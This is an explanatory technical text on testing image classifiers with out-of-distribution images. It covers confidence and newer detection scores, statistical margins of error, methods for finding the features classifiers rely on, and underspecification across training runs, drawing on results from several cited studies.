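The usual form of the test comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel, who scored each image by the classifier's confidence and reported the AUROC. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says their reuse of existing datasets helped because earlier work had often relied on data that was poor or not public.

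The MNIST classifier was a small fully connected network, and the CIFAR classifiers were residual networks. The unrelated inputs included letters, characters, photographs, scenes from a collection called SUN, and two kinds of random noise.

| Trained on | Probe set | AUROC | Mean confidence on probe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 85% | 92% |
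| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |

The network's mean confidence on the black-and-white photographs was 87%, which is high for images unrelated to digits but was low for this network. It gave a random digit a higher confidence than a random photograph about 95% of the time. Its mean confidence on the test digits it got wrong was 86%, about the same as on the photographs and the Omniglot characters. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that these probabilities are misleading as measures of certainty but useful for ranking images.

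They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the mix of images and is therefore hard to interpret without the value that guessing would give. For all the MNIST probe sets together, this area was 76% with the digits as the positive class and 98% with the foreign images as the positive class, using the same scores. Digits made up 20% of the images, so guessing would have given 20% and 80%. The AUROC was 91% either way.

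Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the familiar group inconsistently, once as all the test images and once as only the correctly classified ones. The difference hardly matters for MNIST, where the error rate was 1.69%. But their CIFAR-100 classifier got 20.7% of its test images wrong. If its AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified images differed by 23 points, as Krumpl and colleagues found for confidence on ImageNet, the choice of group would change the result by almost 5 points.

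### Confidence against newer scores

A decade later, confidence is still the standard baseline, but it is rarely the best score. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 scores on their 56 classifiers, which all had the same design (ResNet-50) and training images but different training recipes. The eight probe sets ranged from classes similar to ImageNet's to MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST and synthetic patterns. For each classifier, they ranked the 21 scores by average AUROC. Confidence was among the lower-ranked scores on average. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy, ranked best overall, but its mean rank was 5.15, so it was often not the best choice for a particular classifier.

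They also divided the variation in AUROC by source. The kind of probe set accounted for 34%, and the particular pairing of classifier and score for 21%, more than either the classifier or the score alone. Several high-ranking scores performed at or near their best on the classifier trained with the original recipe, which researchers normally use to develop such scores, but could be mediocre on classifiers trained with other recipes.

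Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks of different designs on their mislabelled ImageNet photographs. These are some of the FPR@95 values:

| Network | Confidence | Energy | ASH | Best of 21 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 88.9% | 86.4% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 74.5% | 95.7% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 67.2% | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 70.8% | 94.2% | 64.4% |

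On each of the eight networks, the best score accepted between 4.7 and 15.8 percentage points fewer foreign images than confidence did. This comparison slightly favours the newer scores, because the best one was chosen after the results were known. ASH, which removes some features and rescales the rest, did worse than confidence on every network. In earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, it had done much better than confidence on far probe sets with a ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 95.7% against 85.2%.

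Whether energy outperforms confidence can depend on the measure. Energy had a better (lower) FPR@95 than confidence on seven of the eight networks, but a worse (lower) AUROC on five of them. Liu and colleagues had a similar result on street numbers in 2020, where energy reduced the FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 48.5% to 35.6% but also reduced the AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. FPR@95 describes a single threshold and AUROC averages over all of them, so a score can improve on one and get worse on the other. FPR@95 matters more to someone who will run a detector at that threshold.

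Benchmarks can also give different results for the same score. Krumpl and colleagues found GRAM to be one of the most consistent scores, with an average AUROC of about 90% over four kinds of probe set. Zhang and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, had measured 61.7% on near sets and 79.7% on far ones, well below the results for confidence. The newer average includes digits, clothing and synthetic patterns, which are probably easy for GRAM, but these can explain only part of the gap, because averaging the older figures with perfect results on them would give only 85%. The two teams presumably used different versions of GRAM or different settings.

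Some probe images are hard for all of these scores. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that scores that use a finished classifier often stop improving when the foreign images resemble the trained classes. It is reasonable for a first test to report both confidence, which readers can compare with ten years of results, and one score based on features. Both can come from the same saved record.

### Common mistakes with confidence

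One mistake is to draw a conclusion from a single striking picture. If 5% of animal photographs get a confidence above 99%, the chance of finding at least one among fifty is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The picture with the median confidence is a fairer example to include in a report.

A mean confidence is easy to misread without the in-distribution figure beside it. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both had a mean confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise, but the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. This is probably because a classifier with a hundred classes has lower confidence on its own test images, so a confidence of 77% is less useful for distinguishing noise from them.

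Mean confidence on the probe images can mislead even when it is compared with the mean on familiar images. Suppose every familiar image has a confidence of 0.90. If every probe image has a confidence of 0.75, the AUROC is 1. But if half of the probe images have 1.00 and half have 0.50, their mean is still 0.75 and the AUROC is only 0.5. A histogram of both groups shows the difference clearly.

Comparing confidences between models is risky because of the softmax temperature. Many programs divide the logits by a number T before applying softmax:

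pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / [exp(z₀/T) + … + exp(z₉/T)]

A higher T makes the probabilities more even. Take a network whose top digit leads the other nine by 10 on a typical test digit and by 6 on a typical picture of clothing:

| Image | Lead | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test digit | 10 | 99.96% | 94.3% |
| Clothing | 6 | 97.8% | 69.1% |

The second model is the same network with the same answers, and in both columns the digit ranks above the clothing. The clothing figures alone would make it look much more cautious. The share of images above a fixed confidence, such as 95%, can mislead in the same way. It is safer to set each model's threshold using its own test images.

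The difference can arise even if nobody sets a temperature, because training also affects the size of the logits. Krumpl and colleagues report that strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two pictures, narrows the range of the top logits.

Temperature can also change the ranking of images. For example, a three-class classifier might give one image logits of (5, 3, −5) and another (4, 1, 1). At T = 1 their confidences are 88.1% and 90.9%, so the second ranks higher. At T = 10 they are 45.7% and 40.3%, so the first ranks higher. Confidence depends mostly on the top logit's lead over the second-highest logit when T is low, and on its average lead over all the classes when T is high. As T grows, the ranking approaches the ranking by logit gap.

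A theorem by Liang and colleagues shows that the logit gap accepts no more unrelated images than confidence does, but only if the temperature T is greater than 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ten digits, T must be above 18. Most testers leave it at 1, so the theorem does not apply to their results.

### How precise a rate is

A false-acceptance rate is an estimate from a sample. For the best score on EVA02-L in the table above, 65.0% of 655 images, the standard error is

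√(0.65 × 0.35 / 655) = 1.86 percentage points

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.7 points either way. The true rate for images of this kind is probably between 61% and 69%.

This calculation treats the images as independent. Images of the same category are often accepted or rejected together, so a second picture of a fur seal adds less information than a picture of something new. If a probe set has m images in each category, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same category, the standard error grows by a factor of

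√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 655 images come from 522 categories, so m is about 1.25. Even a ρ of 0.5 raises the margin only from 3.7 to 3.9 points, or slightly more because the categories differ in size. NINCO has 5,879 images but only 64 categories, about 92 images in each. The margin on EVA02-L's 16.9% for NINCO is 1.0 point if the images are independent, but 5.1 points if ρ is 0.3. NINCO could therefore give a less precise estimate of how the network handles a *new* category, despite having nine times as many images.

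The repeated samples that Rozumnyi and colleagues drew from the other probe sets don't capture this uncertainty, because every sample from a set came from the same list of categories. The tester can include it by resampling whole categories. For NINCO, this means drawing 64 categories with replacement, computing the rate over all their images, and repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates gives the margin without having to guess ρ.

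The threshold also has a sampling error. If it is set to accept 95% of a sample of 400 familiar images, it will accept somewhere between 93% and 97% of such images overall. Rozumnyi and colleagues used 48,365 images, which makes this error negligible.

Comparing two scores on the same images requires a different calculation. On EVA02-L, confidence accepted 70.5% and the best score 65.0%, a difference of 5.5 points or 36 images. Because both rates come from the same 655 images, only the images on which the scores disagree matter. Suppose confidence alone accepts 48 images and the other score alone accepts 12, making 60 disagreements. The standard error of the difference is then about √60/655, or 1.2 points, and the margin is 2.3 points. If the rates came from separate samples, the margin would be 5.1 points, and the advantage would be barely distinguishable from chance. The tester needs the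 scores for each image to do the paired calculation, since the two published percentages don't show how many disagreements there were.

### Variation between training runs

These margins all apply to one trained network. Training makes two networks with different seeds agree on most of the digits, but it constrains their answers for images of clothing or chickens much less.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times and tested each score on all three networks. The networks' accuracy was 95.06%, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points. The AUROCs varied by very different amounts:

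| Score | Near probe sets | Far probe sets |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% ± 0.3 | 90.7% ± 0.4 |
| Energy | 87.6% ± 0.5 | 91.2% ± 0.9 |
| KNN | 90.6% ± 0.2 | 93.0% ± 0.1 |
| ASH | 75.3% ± 1.0 | 78.5% ± 2.6 |
| GRAM | 58.7% ± 4.8 | 71.7% ± 3.2 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations between runs. With only three runs, the 95% margin on an average is about 2.5 times the standard deviation. Energy's margin on far sets is 2.3 points, so its half-point lead over confidence could easily be due to chance. KNN's lead on near sets is 2.6 points, much larger than the margin of either score.

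Networks for the full ImageNet take a lot of computation to train, and Zhang and colleagues used one existing network of each design, so their ImageNet results have no such margins. Krumpl and colleagues had one network for each training recipe, so the differences they attribute to recipes also include any variation between runs of the same recipe. A digit classifier trains in minutes, so a tester can easily do ten runs. When comparing two scores, it is best to compute their difference for each run and then average the differences, because a network that is unusually hard for one score may also be hard for the other.

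## Inferring which features a classifier uses

Dupont's network labelled a photograph of a chicken as a 5. To find out which features produce such answers, a tester with a large probe set usually sorts the images by predicted class and confidence, then looks for what the top images in each class share. This suggests a hypothesis, such as "the network outputs 1 when a picture contains an upright bar". The tester then changes only that property and runs the images through the network again. Only this last step tests the hypothesis, because the sorted images always fit several others.

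### Changing one property at a time

Suppose the images most confidently labelled 1 include photographs of a lamp post, a bottle and a trouser leg. They all contain an upright bar, but they also have only a small bright area, which is in the centre of the frame, so the classifier could be using any of these features. Three edits can distinguish these explanations. The table shows how each edit should change the confidence in 1 under each explanation.

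| Edit | Upright bar matters | Small bright area matters | Bright centre matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the bar by 90° about its centre | falls | unchanged | unchanged |
| Add a second bar beside it | unchanged | falls | unchanged |
| Move the bar to the edge | unchanged | unchanged | falls |

In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) removed objects from images to test which ones affected a classifier's answer. They used CLEVR, which consists of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. One scene contained no sphere, but a classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained one. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect an answer, highlighted a small red cylinder. When the researchers removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. In another scene, the classifier mistakenly detected one cube. Removing a shiny cylinder lowered its confidence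 only to 29.0%, so something else in the scene may have contributed to the mistake.

Erasing an object from a photograph leaves a patch with the wrong texture, and the network may react to the patch. A useful control is to erase an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture. The tester should also compare logits, not just confidences, because the top class's logit can lose much of its lead over the others while its confidence barely changes.

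Besides removing a feature to see whether the classifier's answer depends on it, researchers can show the feature without the class to see whether it is enough by itself to produce the answer. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this with unedited photographs in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They had noticed that a bird feeder was visible in 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. They then found photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Some of these showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

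Removing a feature from an image can miss that the classifier uses it if a second feature is enough to produce the same output. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated the whole procedure with a language model that proposes a feature, edits or generates images to test it, and starts again if its predictions are wrong on new images. They tried it on 130 classifiers deliberately made to depend on particular features, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when the bird is not on a beach.

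Ten more classifiers had two planted features each. The agent found both features in 80% of cases when the classifier needed both, but in only 20% when either was enough. Li and colleagues think the agent probably stopped after finding the first. A person who stops at the first confirmed hypothesis will also miss the second feature.

### Why the top images mislead

People easily find patterns in small samples. Suppose a tester looks at the top six images for a digit and would notice any of 20 properties, such as stripes or a round shape. If each property occurs independently in 30% of the probe images, the chance that a given one appears in at least five of the six is only 1.1%. But the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 20% for a single digit and 89% across all ten. The tester is therefore likely to find a "feature" even if the network's answers don't depend on any of these properties.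 If the tester looked at the top 30 images for each digit instead, a property would almost never appear in at least five-sixths of them by chance.

A network may also assign many kinds of input to the same class. If it labels 40% of striped pictures as 1, but also labels 35% of all the probe images as 1, stripes explain little about its choice. Goodfellow and colleagues described a network that favoured 5 on random noise. With a network like that, almost any property of the probe images could look like a feature of a 5.

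The top images can also be unrepresentative. Researchers often sort pictures by how strongly they activate a single unit in a network, which carries the same risks as sorting by class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a unit that looks like a butterfly detector if judged by its top images, but pictures of butterflies produce activations across the unit's whole range, including zero. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for naming units automatically, produced names that fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but the top 1% and 5% included concepts only slightly related to the name.

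A unit may also respond to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026), which tries to separate them, gives the example of dogs, violins and oceans. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) points out that someone could even build a network in which the natural images that most activate a unit misrepresent what it normally responds to.

Li and colleagues compared their agent with a method that only describes the highest-scoring images. The agent's descriptions were better at predicting how the classifiers would score new pictures. But when another language model judged which description was closer to the planted dependency, it chose the agent's only about 60% of the time, even for strong dependencies.

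### Guarding against false patterns

The tester should set aside half of the probe images before looking at any of them. The tester then uses the other half to form hypotheses and tests those hypotheses on the images set aside.

The tester can take the 50 held-out images with the highest confidence for the class and mix them with 50 random images from the same half, which show how common upright bars are there. A rater who doesn't know the network's answers or which group each image came from then marks the images with an upright bar. If the rater finds a bar in 30 of the top images and 15 of the random ones, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 19 points.

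A second rater can also help catch some false alarms. In the study by Neuhaus and colleagues, one researcher inspected candidate features for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 as spurious. Another checked the list and removed those they disagreed on, which left 322. This check could not recover features that the first researcher had missed.

Asking people to make predictions is a stricter check. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw natural images that strongly activated part of a network, then chose which of two other images would also strongly activate it. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A tester can adapt this by giving people only the written hypothesis and asking them to predict the network's answers.

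The images used to test a hypothesis must be separate from those that suggested it, as they were in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). That study also checked how often the two sets of images shared an ImageNet label, because participants might succeed just by recognising the class. Researchers can also collect new pictures of the suspected feature, as *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) did with Google image searches.

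### Rangoli and microscopy images

The top images for a class may have little in common that a person would recognise, and a group of similar pictures may get many different labels. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) studied the second case in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*. They gave two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, 100 images each of cats, dogs, cars, rangoli patterns and microscopy images. ImageNet's classes cover only the first three. All the images came from datasets on the data-sharing site Kaggle.

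To measure how consistently a network responded to a concept, they averaged its features over the 100 images and divided by the total, so that the values added up to 1. They call this list Q the concept's *blueprint*. They rescaled the features of each image in the same way to get a list P, and computed the KL divergence

D = Σ P(k) log[P(k) / Q(k)], over all features k

They also added a tiny constant to Q to avoid dividing by zero. For three features with a blueprint of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an image with the same proportions has a divergence of 0, and one with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a divergence of 0.84. The rescaling removes the overall size of the features, so this measure can't detect the smaller norms that foreign images often have.

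Both networks had much higher divergences for rangoli and microscopy images than for cats, dogs and cars, and their answers were more scattered. ResNet-50's most common label covered 22% of the rangoli images and 15% of the microscopy images, while MobileNetV2's covered 14% and 12%. The five most common labels together covered 37–63% of these images, compared with 89–99% for cats, dogs and cars.

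Testing a single rangoli would not show how the network labels rangoli in general, because most others would get a different label. The 22% that received the same label is still far above the 0.1% expected for each of the thousand labels if the answers were spread evenly. A comparison with other patterns would be needed to tell whether the network gives that label to rangoli in particular or to patterned pictures of any kind.

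Part of the contrast with familiar concepts comes from how Ponde and colleagues counted the labels. For cats, dogs and cars, they merged detailed labels, such as individual breeds, into broad groups. Without this step, the labels for photographs of dogs would also look scattered, because ImageNet has separate labels for more than a hundred breeds.

With 100 images, the 22% figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and the small differences between the two networks on microscopy could be due to chance. The microscopy images all came from one collection of electron microscope pictures of particles, so they are weak evidence about stained tissue or bacteria. Rangoli may also vary more in appearance than cats do, and the study includes no familiar class chosen to be equally varied.

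The divergence also rose when Ponde and colleagues compared Turkish street scenes with a blueprint made from Indian ones, although both show roads. The images came from different datasets, so a difference in cameras could have contributed. Ponde and colleagues describe their findings as indicative rather than conclusive.

### Classes left out of training

By leaving some classes out of training, a tester can get unfamiliar images in exactly the same style as the familiar ones. Booth and colleagues trained a digit classifier on only 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and a clothing classifier on only pullovers, dresses, sandals, shirts and ankle boots. They then searched the omitted classes for images that these classifiers labelled with high confidence.

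Their method, Bayes-TrEx, uses a second network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image g(z). They trained this generator only on the left-out classes. If f(g(z)) is the classifier's confidence in a chosen class, the search draws lists z with a probability proportional to

p(z) × exp[−(f(g(z)) − 1)² / (2 × 0.05²)]

The first factor favours images that the generator would commonly produce, which makes the search less likely to end in the unrecognisable patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. The second factor favours images with a confidence near 1. It is 0.14 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.0003 at 0.8.

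The search found left-out images that the classifiers labelled with about 99% confidence. Some of the labels made sense. The clothing classifier labelled sneakers as sandals or ankle boots, for example, but it also labelled various bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots. The bags suggest that it does not need the shape of a shoe to label an image "ankle boot", though they don't show what it uses instead. Booth and colleagues saw few reasonable matches between the left-out digits and the labels the classifier gave them.

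Like any search, this one can't show how common such mistakes are, but running the classifier on the real bags in Fashion-MNIST would give that rate in seconds. The search is more useful for rare failures. On 15,000 CLEVR test images, the classifier never wrongly predicted with high confidence that a scene contained two cylinders, so the rate on such images is probably below 1 in 5,000. Bayes-TrEx still generated examples of this failure. But it depends on the generator and currently works only when z is fairly short, so a failed search is weak evidence that no such image exists.

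### Confident answers from fragments

A classifier may use a feature that no person could name. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest fragment of an image that a classifier would still label confidently. Their algorithm replaces pixels one at a time with the average pixel value, always choosing the pixel whose replacement lowers confidence least. The pixels that last longest form the fragment.

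A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a 5% fragment contains about 51. A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of such fragments correctly, compared with 95.2% of full images, and was slightly more confident on the fragments. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people who looked at 5% fragments got 19.2% right. Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for confident answers based on parts of an image without recognisable content.

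An image with 95% of its pixels masked is far from the training data, so the network's confidence might be an accident of extrapolation. To check this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments alone. These reached 95.0% accuracy on fragments of test images, which suggests that the fragments contain patterns that predict the class. But the original network had the whole image available when the algorithm chose the pixels, so the positions of the pixels could also reveal that network's answer.

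A sufficient fragment may not be what the network uses when it classifies the full image. On CIFAR-10, a faster version of the algorithm found different fragments that were also sufficient. The fragments are also specific to a network. A second ResNet-18, trained separately, correctly classified only 25.8% of the fragments found for the first.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the borders. For a pizza, they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. Such results suggest hypotheses that unrelated photographs can test. If the plate matters, the network should label pictures of empty plates "pizza" more often than pictures of other round objects on tables.

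### Searching instead of sorting

A fixed probe set can only suggest features that its pictures contain. Ten thousand pictures also average only ten per ImageNet label, and many labels may get none. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by searching for pictures that raise the probability of one chosen class. The search needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

The method starts from the text "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws the picture, the classifier scores it, and two language model agents rewrite the text based on whether the score rose or fell and how far it still has to rise. The method also tests individual words from successful descriptions by generating a picture from each word alone. It then lists the words that raise the score most, in ranked order.

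For a ResNet-50, the pictures that triggered "snorkel" often showed water, waves or marine animals, and did not have to contain a snorkel. For a vision transformer, straight lines triggered "horizontal bar", and scenes of typing triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. Carnemolla and colleagues also tested a classifier with a known fault, trained on photographs in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. The search identified "water" for the water birds and "branch" for the land birds.

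Carnemolla and colleagues' main measure is less convincing. It scores the similarity between the words found and the class name, which was 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the transformer, against 0.03 for random words. A low score could mean that the search failed or that it correctly found a feature unrelated to the name, so the measure is a poor test of whether the words are right. They acknowledge that low scores can reflect real biases in the classifier.

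The search is also more likely to find features that have names. It did badly on "howler monkey", where the classifier apparently uses the texture of foliage, and it would probably miss the fragments that Carter and colleagues describe. It is also slow. Each class may take up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, or just over four hours.

A search reveals more than a fixed probe set when the trigger is rare, when the probe set lacks suitable pictures, or when the tester cares about one particular class. However, a generated picture of "water" may contain many things besides water. A tester who suspects that water triggers "snorkel" should therefore collect a few hundred ordinary photographs of water without snorkels and a similar number of other outdoor scenes, then count how often each group gets the label.

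## Comparing models that agree on the benchmark

If two digit classifiers each read 98% of the test digits correctly, they can disagree on at most 4% of them, because each gets only 2% wrong. Their accuracy on digits doesn't limit how often they can disagree on photographs of chickens or clothes, so these photographs can reveal differences that don't show up on the benchmark.

### Equal scores from different functions

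D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training source. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, then determine which model it returns.

The paper illustrates the idea with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so early case counts can't distinguish the two epidemics. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and less than 5% in the second.

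To look for the same problem in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger dataset, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it on ImageNet. They tested all 80 networks on ObjectNet, which shows some of ImageNet's classes in unusual settings and positions. The networks had been trained on these classes, so their answers can be scored, and the change from ImageNet to ObjectNet is a covariate shift.

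| | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 75.9% | 25.9% |
| ResNet-50, disagreement between two networks | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| BiT, accuracy | 86.2% | 52.0% |
| BiT, disagreement between two networks | 6.4% | 25.3% |

The ResNets' accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points, yet two of them typically gave different labels to 16% of the photographs. On ObjectNet they disagreed on about half the photographs. Part of this increase comes from the choice of classes, since the same networks disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs in the 113 classes that ObjectNet covers.

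Seeds also affected the networks' accuracy on damaged images. On heavily pixelated photographs, the ResNets had a mean accuracy of 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times the variation on ordinary photographs. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, so picking the seed with the best test score would not reliably have given the most robust network.

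Agreement between networks trained from different seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If such marks predict the label in the training data, networks trained from every seed are likely to learn them and make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can be common. On ObjectNet, two ResNets agreed on 49.1% of the photographs, but each was right on only about 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23%.

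### Measuring disagreement without labels

The disagreement rate d is the share of images to which two models give different labels. It needs no correct answers, so a tester can compute it for any probe set. To interpret it, the tester also needs to know how often the models would disagree by chance. If model A gives label k to a share aₖ of the images, and model B to a share bₖ, the chance level for a digit classifier is

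e = 1 − (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ + … + a₉b₉)

Suppose two digit classifiers label 100 photographs of clothing and use only the labels 3, 5 and 8:

| | B answers 8 | B answers 5 | B answers 3 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A answers 8** | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| **A answers 5** | 5 | 12 | 13 | 30 |
| **A answers 3** | 5 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total for B** | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

The two models agree on 30 + 12 + 12 = 54 of the 100 photographs, so their disagreement rate, d, is 46%. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 34%, so the disagreement rate expected by chance, e, is 66%. Cohen's kappa, 1 − d/e, is a common summary of agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level, and here it is 0.30. If both models had used all ten digits equally often, e would be 90%, and the same d would give a kappa of 0.49.

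The correction matters most when each model gives most of the photographs a single label. If both label 90% of the photographs as 8 and spread the rest evenly over the other labels, they will disagree on only about 19% by chance. A disagreement rate of 19% is therefore no sign that they respond to the same features. However, having the same most common label is also a similarity between the models, and kappa does not measure it, so it is best to report both models' label histograms as well.

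Two networks can also give different labels when their outputs hardly differ. Suppose one gives 11% to the digit 3, the other gives 11% to the digit 5, and both spread the rest evenly over the other digits. Their labels differ, but the distance between their outputs is only about 0.01, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If each gave its digit 99% instead, the distance would be about 0.99. Networks whose outputs are close to ten equal probabilities could therefore have a high disagreement rate while behaving almost identically. Averaging this distance over the probe set reveals such cases.

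A tester comparing two designs also needs to train each with several seeds. Five networks per design give ten pairs within each design and 25 pairs across them. If networks of the same design disagree on 40% of the clothing photographs and networks of different designs disagree on 42%, the choice of design explains very little of the disagreement. Because the pairs share networks, treating the 25 cross-design pairs as independent would make the margin of error too small.

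Disagreement between seeds proves that the training data did not settle the answer, because the same data led to both. It doesn't tell the tester which model is right. (Some researchers do use agreement between models to estimate accuracy without labels, but this requires further assumptions.)

### Training two answers on purpose

Researchers can also train a network to give several different answers, rather than rely on different seeds to produce different models. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces one such method, DivDis, and illustrates it with a classifier for cows and camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that uses only the background will score as well as one that uses the animal.

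DivDis uses a network with two or more output layers, or *heads*, on top of shared features. Each head has to label the training images correctly. At the same time, the heads have to give statistically independent answers on a separate set of unlabelled images. The training loss measures their dependence by the mutual information,

I = Σ p(i, j) log[p(i, j) / (p(i) q(j))], over all pairs of labels i and j

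where p(i, j) is the share of images that get label i from one head and j from the other, and p(i) and q(j) are the shares for each head alone. The product p(i) q(j) is the same chance level as before.

Simply rewarding disagreement would not work. With two classes, a head could look at the background and answer the opposite of the other head, which also looks at the background. For heads that use each label half the time, the possibilities are:

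| Answers of the two heads | Disagreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always opposite | 100% | 0.69 |
| Independent | 50% | 0 |

Another term in the loss discourages a head from giving the same label to all the unlabelled images. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most (16 by default) and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. In the example, one photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the heads.

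Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in which every water bird in the training set appeared over water and every land bird over land. The unlabelled photographs included all four combinations of bird and background. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, while two independently trained networks reached 34.8%. Choosing between those two networks with the same kind of labels raised accuracy only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to use the background. So when one feature is much easier to learn than another, comparing networks trained from different seeds can miss the ambiguity.

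The method doesn't always find the better function. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, while an earlier method, JTT, reached 81.1%. But JTT needed extra labels identifying the groups to tune its settings, and without them its accuracy fell to 40.6%.

### Tanks, brightness and smiling faces

The company Aligned AI worked on the same problem under the name *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept learned in a narrow setting to a wider one. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe a classifier they trained to detect tanks in forests. All the training photographs with tanks were bright, and all those without were dark. The classifier separated these perfectly, but it confused brightness with tanks on unlabelled photographs where the pattern was less strict.

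Their algorithm used the unlabelled photographs to find a second classifier that also fitted the training labels, then picked out the photographs on which the two classifiers differed most. Leask and colleagues write that the two most extreme photographs were enough for a person to see which classifier detected tanks. They give no accuracies and do not explain how the algorithm works, so the example illustrates the idea but does not show how often it succeeds.

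Leask and colleagues based the experiment on a well-known story that they call apocryphal. In it, the Pentagon trained a network to find camouflaged tanks and later discovered that it had learned to recognise the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. In some versions the network had to tell tanks from empty forest, and in others American tanks from Russian ones. Depending on the version, it relied on sunshine, cloud, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The story probably began with a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early research, although the researchers had chosen their training photographs to avoid this problem. Leask and colleagues' classifier and the bird experiments show that a network can fail in this way, but the tank story is not evidence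 of it.

Aligned AI also published a benchmark, HappyFaces. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, the word always matches the expression. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression, using these images and an unlabelled set in which the word and expression sometimes don't match. The *mix rate* is the share of mismatched images in the unlabelled set.

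The score is the average accuracy of both classifiers over the four combinations of word and expression. A program that reads the word for both tasks gets 100% on one and 50% on the other. It scores 75% without separating the features, so only higher scores count as progress.

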